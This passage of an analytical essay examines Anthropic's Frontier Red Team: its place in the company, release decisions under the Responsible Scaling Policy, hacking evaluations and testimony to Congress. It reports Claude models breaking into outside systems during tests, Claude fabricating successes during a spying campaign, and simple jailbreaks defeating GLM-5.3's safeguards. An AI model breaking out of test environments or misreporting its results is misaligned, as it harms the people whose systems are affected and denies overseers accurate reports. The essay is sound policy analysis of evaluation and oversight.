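The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two officers have made it. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes).

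The policy doesn't mention the Frontier Red Team at any of these stages. In 2025, the team's engineers contributed to "capability reports that directly inform model release decisions", according to Anthropic's job ad for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*. Anthropic also told applicants that their code would determine which models it released. This was an exaggeration, because the officers could weigh a bad score against other evidence.

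Other people check the assessments. For its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed an internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate.

An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. But if the two officers consider a warning from the red team and release the model anyway, they haven't necessarily broken any rule.

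Anthropic releases many models between Risk Reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For a weaker model, the argument can be short. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, Anthropic pointed out that the model was no more capable than its most advanced models.

### What changed after 2025

The biggest change is in what happens when the safeguards aren't good enough. The table compares the current policy with the one in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

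| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | A Capability Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections | A Risk Report that can cover several models |
| Timing | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements to a trained model | Every three to six months, plus extra analyses of much more capable models |
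| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic won't train or deploy the model | Anthropic must delay in two situations that depend on its competitors, and may delay in others |

Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency, so three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make a ninefold rise.

Anthropic weakened the promise because it argues that if one company stops while others carry on, the developers with the poorest protections set the pace. It still promises to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But it now treats its more ambitious standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to meet alone. The two officers therefore now have more discretion, and a worrying test result is less likely to force a particular decision.

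The tests had already become less decisive. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations it had specified in advance and began to require a written case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. A written case can include more evidence than a fixed pass mark, which can miss a new danger or signal one too soon. But it is harder to enforce and gives people more room to argue for the answer they want. By February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

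In its latest Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR, the outside evaluator, agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

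A model like Model 2 can be dangerous without reaching a customer, so Anthropic also has to decide when its own staff may use a model. Before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviours appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Reviews like this fall mostly within the Alignment team's field, and the red team's work on misuse matters more when Anthropic is about to give a model to people outside the company.

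### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the ten-day delay

In February 2025, five members of the red team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received the results of a controlled trial, which indicated that the next version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarizing an investigation by TIME, the five rushed back to a hotel room, turned a bed on its side to make a desk, and studied the results for hours, but still weren't sure whether the model was safe.

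Small trials often leave this kind of doubt. Suppose four of ten novices complete a task with a model's help, and one of ten without it. Even a gap that large could be chance. If the model made no difference and five of the 20 people were going to succeed anyway, at least four of the five would land in the helped group about 15 percent of the time. If six succeeded with help and one without, the equivalent chance would be about 3 percent. Even then, the evaluators would have to judge whether the task was close enough to building a real weapon.

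In mid-February, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Amodei learned in a Slack message that senior members of the safety team were worried, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). "Safety team" here probably means the red team or a group that included it. A team in any department could have sent the chief executive such a message, so reporting to Clark seems to have given the red team no special advantage.

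Anthropic delayed the release for ten days, then launched the model without the ASL-3 safeguards, which it first used three months later. Ten days is very little time to recruit people and run a new trial, so the decision probably depended mostly on a closer look at results the company already had.

The delay was a significant setback for a company racing its competitors, though short by the standards of most industries. Herb Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Goldman that the test of Anthropic's seriousness was whether it would put its business second to legitimate security concerns from its policy team. Anthropic passed a small version of that test in February 2025, but the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if the delay were a year.

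### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary use of ASL-3

Three months later, the evidence supported the same conclusion, but Anthropic made a different decision. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told him that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic.

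Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but its policy required a positive case that the model was safely below it. The test results were too uncertain to make that case, so Anthropic applied stricter safeguards. The same rule applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic evidently thought passed. The two decisions may have differed mainly in how confident the company was that the danger was still some way off.

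Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. It described overlapping protections that included classifiers running during conversations, later monitoring, limits on access, and a bounty for people who found ways around the defences. Running the safeguards took money and staff time, and they probably blocked some questions from legitimate biology users. There is no sign that the decision to use them delayed the launch.

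On May 14, shortly before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the security part of ASL-3 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people the safeguards had to stop. It reasoned that the threat came much more from large numbers of users getting round a model's defences than from a few employees stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

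The safeguards also had a large gap. Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 report that its biology classifiers hadn't run on conversations between its models and its contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the chance that one of them was building a weapon was low. But the safeguards that the red team's tests had helped persuade the company to introduce didn't cover all the model's users during that time.

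### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The RSP doesn't seem to have required Anthropic to limit the release. The current version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is for hacking, and the policy's changelog shows no sign that Anthropic removed one after April, so the decision was probably voluntary. The red team seems to have had a large part in that decision, since Revell's article links the launch of Glasswing to the hacking abilities that Graham described.

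Nobody could know how many people would misuse the model, or how long other companies would take to build one as good. Defenders needed time to use their head start, but each month of restricted access kept the model from honest customers and from defenders outside the project.

A cynic would call the episode marketing, since warning that a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it. People made similar accusations before Mythos existed. Goldman wrote in 2025 that the red team was partly a marketing tool that reinforced the company's reputation for safety. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, accused Amodei of using safety fears to win rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called Huang's comments "an outrageous lie".

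Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The UK AI Security Institute's tests and US agencies' demand for Mythos during the court fight are better evidence that the warning was real. The warning seems to have been largely accurate, and it was probably good publicity too.

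It is harder to say whether Glasswing achieved its purpose. In its first annual account of its public mission, Anthropic (2026) wrote that defenders had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. But in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). By those figures, about 4 percent of the flaws reported to maintainers were fixed.

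The two sources may count different things, since a company that finds a flaw in its own software doesn't need to record it in Anthropic's ledger. Repairs also take time, and the ledger may not include the latest ones. Still, finding a flaw does little for the software's users until someone repairs it. If attackers get similar tools before maintainers have made the repairs, much of the head start is wasted. The red team's warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that this was starting to happen by November 2026.

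Anthropic later found a way to sell the same technology more widely. In June 2026 it released one new model in two forms, according to its system card. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Releasing both forms reduced the commercial cost of restricting Mythos, but made the company rely much more on its safeguards.

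### The delay of November 2026

Shortcomings in those safeguards caused Anthropic's latest delay. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay, which Amodei said he might extend if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

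Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the six-week delay applied to a model's training. The passages CyberScoop quoted from Amodei's essay are about release and internal use, though Anthropic may have delayed training too.

In the biology cases of 2025, the company was unsure whether its models were dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. By late 2026 it assumed that its best models could do serious harm, and was unsure whether the safeguards would work. The Safeguards team builds and tests most of those safeguards, so its results may now affect release dates more than the red team's. The red team can still find a danger that nobody has built a safeguard against, as it did with hacking.

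### Who runs the RSP evaluations now

In August 2025, the Frontier Red Team ran the tests. Anthropic's job ad described the hiring group as "the team behind the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) Evaluations". Its engineers had built systems that could run thousands of tests at once, and monitoring that detected sudden jumps in ability while a model was training. The ad gave biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and surviving without help) as examples of what they tested.

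Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a transfer since then, but its descriptions of the team have changed. It no longer mentioned the RSP in its job ads from early 2026, and in November it described the team's fields as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Biology may come under national security, but it had been one of the team's main subjects, so it is odd that Anthropic didn't mention it.

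The team very probably still takes part in the hacking tests. In July 2026 it published the review of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations that uncovered the three break-ins. In September, Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's hacking skills using ExploitBench and ExploitGym, as the red team had done for Mythos Preview. It is less clear who runs the biology tests. They may have moved to another team at any time after August 2025, perhaps when the Anthropic Institute opened in March 2026, or they may never have moved.

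If the biology tests have moved out of the red team, the team now works mainly on hacking, for which the RSP has no threshold. Its results would then affect releases mostly through voluntary decisions like the one on Mythos, and the team's place in the company would matter little to the formal process. If the tests haven't moved, Clark's Institute produces much of the evidence on two of the four dangers that Anthropic's rules cover.

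## How findings reach the public and lawmakers

Anthropic expects the Frontier Red Team to tell outsiders what it finds. The team's most visible outlet is Red, the blog it launched in August 2025. Anthropic modelled the blog on the informal research notes of its Alignment Science and Interpretability teams, so the red team can post a result without waiting for a new model or writing a full paper. That month, Keane Lucas also gave a talk at DEF CON, the team's first there, according to Goldman. Lucas argued that AI models were already better at simulated attacks than many security professionals realized, and that defenders needed to use them too.

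Other channels are less open. Graham, the head of the red team, wrote in his CV that he often briefs allied governments and major news organizations. In 2026, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the government, he and Josh Tilstra of the company's national security policy staff led a closed briefing for House members. Someone who attended told CyberScoop that members of both parties mostly wanted to preserve America's lead in computing power. They also asked whether the government was using Mythos and what effect the supply chain designation had had.

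### Which details stay secret

Anthropic usually warns the people who can fix a problem before it tells the public. In September 2025 it detected hackers using Claude for a spying campaign. It notified the targets and the authorities, and gave technical clues to other AI companies. In July 2026 it began contacting three organizations whose systems its models had broken into, and published an account three days later. It did not name the organizations, and promised to release one lightly redacted transcript.

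In biology, Anthropic withholds details that could help someone build a weapon, and it has published even less about the nuclear tests. Goldman wrote in passing that Claude could not reveal sensitive nuclear information, but outsiders cannot check this.

These precautions are sensible. They also mean that readers often get a conclusion with only part of the evidence for it.

### The March 2025 progress report

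The team's March 2025 progress report, which covers a year of work and four model releases, is a good example of what Anthropic does share. Anthropic wrote that Claude improved in that year from a high school student's level to an undergraduate's in hacking contests. On one public set of challenges meant for high schools, it went from solving less than a quarter to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder public test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5 percent for the company's best model a year earlier.

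Claude did much worse on a realistic network of about 50 machines, where it could not complete an attack alone. With software tools that one of the team's researchers had developed with academics, it could follow simple instructions to carry out an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

The biology results were also mixed. On a test about solving problems in a virology laboratory, Claude had gone from below world-class experts to comfortably above them. It was better than human experts at planning DNA cloning but worse at interpreting scientific figures. In a small trial, Anthropic employees and outside participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with Claude seemed to do better than people with only the internet, but even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

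Anthropic judged that its models were below its danger thresholds but getting closer to needing ASL-3 safeguards. It called for deeper cooperation with governments and "appropriately targeted external oversight".

The trial was probably the one that had worried the team in Santa Clara a month earlier, before Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. Anthropic didn't mention the delay in the report, so readers would not have learned from it that a safety concern had just held up a release. Anthropic wrote that the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower". That may be true over several years, since a company that plans its tests in advance can avoid longer delays later.

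### A forecast from unpublished tests

In December 2025, Graham told the House that what the company calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" might exist by late 2026 or early 2027. He was repeating the forecast that Clark had based on unpublished hacking tests.

Graham then argued that leading in AI in 2026 and 2027 would probably bring large gains in hacking, military power and intelligence, and that the United States should therefore keep advanced chips away from its adversaries, including China.

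The tests support only the first step of this argument, that models were getting better at long hacking tasks. Anthropic also had to make three reasonable assumptions that hacking scores can't establish: that the trend would continue, that skill in other fields would rise with it, and that chip controls would keep China behind.

The forecast has held up well in hacking. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. That is a reason to take Clark's judgement seriously, though outsiders still can't tell how much of the forecast came from the tests rather than his general sense of the field.

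### Graham's testimony to the House

Anthropic's report on the spying campaign led to Graham's appearance in Congress. On November 26, 2025, three Republican chairmen cited the report when they asked the company to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The hearing took place three weeks later.

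*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's official transcript, describes the campaign in detail. Graham said with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party was responsible. Anthropic based this conclusion on the group's network, its choice of targets, and its working hours, which matched the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks. The hackers targeted about 30 companies and governments and succeeded in a handful of cases.

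Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that one human operator with Claude could match a team of ten. The two estimates agree only at the upper end, where the operator does a tenth of the work. If Claude does 80 percent, the operator does a fifth and can match only a team of five. Checking Claude's output would reduce the advantage further.

Graham acknowledged that Claude invented passwords and reported successes that hadn't happened, so the hackers had to check its results. They also had to approve the most important steps and used no fundamentally new techniques.

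Most of this evidence came from monitoring Claude's users, which isn't the red team's main work. The team's own hacking tests take up about one paragraph of Graham's written statement. Policy staff probably helped write the rest. Two weeks earlier, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Both men opened with nearly the same words, including a description of Anthropic as the fourth-most valuable private company in the world.

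Graham's best supported request is for faster ways to share information about threats, because Anthropic had learned something that other companies and the government needed to know quickly. He asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" and said companies also needed ways to warn one another, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

Graham also wanted the industry to give defenders better models. This is a natural response to attackers who use AI, although he gave no figures on how much the models help defenders.

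The campaign is weaker support for Graham's request that Congress give CAISI's testing a basis in law. The hackers deceived a model that was already on the market and split the work among many accounts so that each piece looked harmless. Testing before release can measure a model's hacking ability, but it probably wouldn't have stopped them. Graham's better argument was that the government knows things about hacking that companies don't. In his disclosure form, Graham (2025) described Anthropic's testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary and unpaid, but he told the House that CAISI's tests help the company launch commercial models more quickly.

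The request for chip export controls goes furthest beyond the evidence. Graham argued that the hackers had to use Claude, where Anthropic could catch them, because US policy had kept China from getting the chips to build an equally good model. He may have been right, but Anthropic can see only the attackers who use Claude. If other groups were using Chinese models at the same time, its monitoring would have missed them, and Graham's argument would have looked just as convincing.

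Google did support his broader warning. Royal Hansen, a vice president at the company, told the same hearing that Google had found malicious software that used language models to hide or change its own code during an attack. Google also sells AI, so its interests overlap with Anthropic's, but it made this discovery by monitoring different attackers.

### Industry standards and GLM-5.3

By July 2026, Graham was asking for more than he had asked of Congress. Revell reported on July 23 that Graham wanted safety standards for the whole industry and warned of models that could hack systems, blackmail users and try to improve themselves. That day, Anthropic stopped all its own cybersecurity evaluations because it had noticed that Claude might have reached the internet during some of them. Graham may not have known this when he gave the interview.

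Two months later, the team published its findings on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the attacks they tried on safeguarded Claude models failed. Anthropic labelled the post both "Frontier Red Team" and "Policy".

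*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives more of the numbers. On ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap small enough to be chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent.

CAISI had already tested GLM-5.3 and judged it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave it a score of 61.1 percent, compared with 100 percent for the best US result. These figures look very different from Anthropic's partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success. Anthropic also used a different baseline, a model it had announced five months before. That comparison is a fair way to find out whether a dangerous ability has spread, but not a good way to measure how far behind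 China is, because American models had improved since then.

Other testers agree that such abilities are spreading. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular also runs evaluations for Anthropic, so it isn't a fully independent check. UK AISI is a better one, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

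The claim that GLM-5.3 was released "without meaningful safeguards" is more debatable. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vonk points out that Anthropic didn't mention the wait. Safeguards that fail so easily may not be meaningful, but the post would lead readers to think Z.ai took less care than it did.

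Vonk also notes that the post ends with a request for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The request could be sincere and also suit a company competing with cheap open models. The test results don't settle what governments should do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the model lent credibility to both sides of the debate over open weights. A Lawfare column called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and said governments should concentrate on stronger defences. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that defenders could use GLM-5.3 too.

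### Do the findings match the company's positions?

The table pairs four of Anthropic's findings with the policies they support. The last column gives a related finding that is awkward for the company.

| Finding | Anthropic policy it supports | Finding against Anthropic's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving fast in hacking and biology (March 2025) | Voluntary government testing, targeted oversight | Claude gave novices some help in planning a biological weapon |
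| Hackers automated most of a spying campaign (December 2025) | CAISI testing, threat sharing, chip export controls | The hackers got around Claude's safeguards |
| Models can hack systems (July 2026) | Industry-wide safety standards | Claude models reached outside systems during tests |
| GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks (September 2026) | Government tests of its successors | Limiting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders only about five months |

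All four findings support something Anthropic wanted. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the company's policies assume that powerful AI is dangerous. Almost any evidence of danger will support them, so an impartial team could have produced the same two columns.

The findings in the last column don't prove impartiality either. They are bad for Anthropic's business or reputation, but a lawmaker could use most of them to argue for the regulation Anthropic wants. A finding that a danger was smaller than people feared would be better evidence of impartiality, because it would weaken the company's policy case.

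Anthropic has published some findings like that, including Claude's failure on the 50-machine network and Graham's statement that the hackers used no fundamentally new techniques. But both appear as qualifications in accounts of a growing threat, and a busy legislator could easily miss them.

The July 2026 disclosure was probably the most embarrassing. Anthropic found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed them. Anthropic went public within a week and said it was arranging a review by METR.

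But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic started looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem on July 21. Anthropic also interpreted the incidents before any outsider could, describing them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and listing ways they differed from OpenAI's. Five days later, UK AISI reported misconduct by Mythos 5 in one of its own tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was studying both sets of incidents in depth.

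### The charge of regulatory capture

Jensen Huang accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Goldman reports that Huang also said Amodei was trying to "control the entire industry". Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made the same charge against the legislation Amodei proposed that November. The proposal includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

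The charge could hold even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely fears AI and every result it publishes is accurate. Anthropic still chooses most of the tests and decides which results to publish. It then recommends rules that resemble what it already does, which would require rivals to build what Anthropic already has. Amodei followed his proposed principles for legislation with a section on the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

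The cost would also fall unevenly. If a law required tests costing $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and limits on open-weight models would remove a cheap alternative to Claude. A reputation for caution also helps a company win government contracts. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, told Goldman that companies known for safety and transparency "help shape the rules".

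Amodei dismissed Huang's comments as a lie and a "bad-faith distortion". The details of Anthropic's proposals are a better reply. Graham told the House that the company's transparency framework was for the largest AI developers, so a firm with $100 million in sales might well be exempt. The rules would also bind Anthropic. It is also normal for a company to adopt a practice it believes in and then recommend it to others, and critics would have more reason to complain if Anthropic demanded rules it didn't follow itself.

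The critics have interests too. Huang's company sells the chips whose export Anthropic wants to restrict, and Sacks advises an administration that Anthropic has sued. By September 2026, OpenAI was also issuing warnings. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, published by Global News, the Associated Press asked what both companies had to gain. Their agreement could mean that the danger is real, or that both companies, as market leaders, would benefit from the same rules.

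The charge is most convincing on chips and open-weight models, where the restrictions would fall mainly on other companies. It is weaker on testing and transparency, where Anthropic would face the same requirements as its largest rivals and outsiders would be better able to contradict it.

### What outsiders can't check

Publishing more posts wouldn't settle the argument, because readers don't know what the team left out. If the team ran 100 tests and half showed a large jump in ability, it could publish 18 that showed a jump and two that didn't. Every post would be accurate, but 90 percent of the published results would show a jump, compared with 50 percent of all the results.

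Anthropic could publish a skewed selection of its results without any wish to mislead, since a surprising result makes a better post than a dull one. It also has good reasons to withhold some results, especially in biology. Outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient.

Secret tests, like those behind Clark's forecast, keep the answers out of a model's training data, but nobody outside the company can check them for badly designed tasks or repeat the measurement.

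In its March 2025 report, Anthropic gave Claude's scores on public hacking challenges, which outsiders could repeat. It also wrote new challenges to confirm that Claude hadn't already seen the answers, but outsiders had to take the company's word for those results.

The claims about GLM-5.3 are easier to check than most of the team's claims about Claude, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and test it. To check Claude's full abilities, outsiders need Anthropic to give them a version without the usual safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI have had such access, so Anthropic could let them run its secret tests and publish their own conclusions. The company could also list every test it runs in a field and mark the results it considers too dangerous to release.

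## What the placement does to incentives and independence

A manager can influence a testing team without changing any results, by praising some projects more than others or asking about only certain findings. While the Frontier Red Team was in the policy organization, its manager's job included persuading governments to take AI risk seriously, whereas a manager in research would have been responsible for finishing models.

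Jen Weedon, who lectures at Columbia University and studies how to red-team AI, told Goldman that a red team's place on the organization chart shapes its incentives. She thought Anthropic was signalling that catastrophic risks are political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She said the placement probably gave the company leverage in Washington, but it also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Goldman's article gives no example of the placement changing a finding, so Weedon's point about incentives is more a prediction than an observation.

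Wendy Anderson, the former Defense Department staffer, told Goldman that trust determines which companies get the most valuable and sensitive work. If so, a credible warning from the red team also slightly improves Anthropic's chances of winning future contracts. The events of 2026 only partly support this. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk despite its reputation for caution, while other agencies used Mythos, probably because it was so good at finding flaws.

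Herb Lin of Stanford wanted to see whether Anthropic would put security concerns ahead of its business, and said this would depend on who was in charge at the time. Fifteen months later Amodei still runs the company, but it has much more to lose. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts its market value at about $1 trillion in late November, shortly after it went public. A delay that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost shareholders about $10 billion. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

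In October 2026 Amodei argued about the company's record with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed costly decisions, including strict biology safeguards, the delay of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and to the weaker promises in the RSP. The biology safeguards and the Mythos delay come closest to Lin's test, because Anthropic accepted a commercial cost after its own tests gave worrying results. The red team reported to Clark both times, but Amodei might have made the same decisions if it had reported to a research chief.

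### Kent, Gates and the distance from policymakers

Intelligence agencies have argued about a similar problem since the 1940s. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to get guidance, but not so close that they lose objectivity. He worried about both dangers, though people now mostly associate him with the case for distance. Robert Gates, who took charge of the CIA's analysis in 1982 and became the agency's director in 1991, favored closer ties. He thought analysis was wasted if it didn't help officials with their decisions, and wanted analysts to know those officials' problems well.

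Both approaches have gone wrong. In September 1962 Kent's office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but a spy plane photographed them there the following month. At Gates's confirmation hearings in 1991, former analysts accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

Kent's argument implies that a red team inside a policy organization will gradually come to prefer questions whose answers help the company's case, while Gates's implies that a team in research will write accurate reports that officials don't use. Graham's briefings to governments and testimony to Congress are some evidence of the benefits Gates expected. The drift Kent feared is harder to detect. Most of the team's blog posts were technical pieces on cybersecurity, which is mild evidence against a strong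 drift, but Graham went well beyond his team's findings when he asked for chip controls in his testimony.

A case from 2002 suggests that a group's place in the organization chart doesn't by itself determine how independent its analysis is. The State Department's intelligence bureau, a small group inside a policy department, correctly disagreed with the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The CIA, which belonged to no policy department, got this wrong. The bureau could also record its dissent in the written estimate. Anthropic has only a partial equivalent, because internal feedback on a Risk Report normally reaches the board after the decision.

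### The auditors' rule

Corporate auditors care less about which executive a tester works for than about whether anyone can take concerns above the executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal audit as a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board, and checks whether the company's risk management works.

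Schuett bases this on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use and which he had applied to AI companies in a separate article. The first line is the people who provide the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal auditors, who tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. The model is meant to keep people from duplicating work or leaving risks uncovered.

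The Frontier Red Team fits best in the second line, whether it reports to policy, to research or to the Institute. Its engineers built the tests that Anthropic relies on, so they can't also judge those tests independently. On the audit view, moving the team from one executive to another will therefore change little. It matters more whether someone tells the board when the tests were poor or when executives ignored them. The uncertainty over who now runs the biology tests also looks more important on this view. Anthropic's managers presumably know, but an auditor would want the answer in writing.

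Schuett warns that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognize bad practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that audits of a model go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of how a company makes decisions last longer and cost less. An auditor at Anthropic could therefore do useful work without repeating the red team's tests, for example by checking whether the worries about Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Amodei as soon as they should have.

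### Pressure from both sides

Unlike a CIA analyst, who mainly has to resist the policymaker's preferred answer, a tester at an AI company may face two opposing pressures. People who want to release a model would like to hear that it is safe, while those who want governments to act on AI risk have more use for evidence that models are dangerous.

An invented example shows how this affects the weight a result deserves. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and a tester raises the alarm for a share *a* of the dangerous models and a share *b* of the safe ones. When the tester raises the alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*). The table compares a neutral tester with two who lean in opposite directions.

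| Tester | Alarm if dangerous (*a*) | Alarm if safe (*b*) | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Under release pressure | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |
| Close to advocates | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |

A tester under release pressure raises few alarms, so the ones it does raise are very believable, but its silence isn't very reassuring. A tester close to advocates raises alarms readily, so its silence is very reassuring but its alarms are less believable. There is no evidence that the red team was biased to anywhere near this degree, but its place in the policy organization was a reason to trust its reassurances a little more than its warnings.

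This doesn't hold for tests of Anthropic's own safeguards. The company benefits most if people believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that Claude's safeguards work, so advocates and the people releasing models would both like those safeguards to do well in tests. The red team's post on GLM-5.3 supported that view, since the team's attacks got past the Chinese model's safeguards and failed against Claude's. The result may be accurate, but outside checks are most valuable for results like this.

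Anthropic has already overreached once on a related subject. According to Calvin, it told Congress in a letter that the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as a sign of misaligned goals, then later walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

### Four possible homes for the team

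The ratings below are judgements based on what has happened at Anthropic and with its outside testers.

| Home | Access to models | Distance from release pressure | Distance from advocacy | Freedom to publish | Usefulness to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | High | Low | Fairly high | Medium | Medium |
| Policy | High | Medium | Low | Medium, but encouraged | High |
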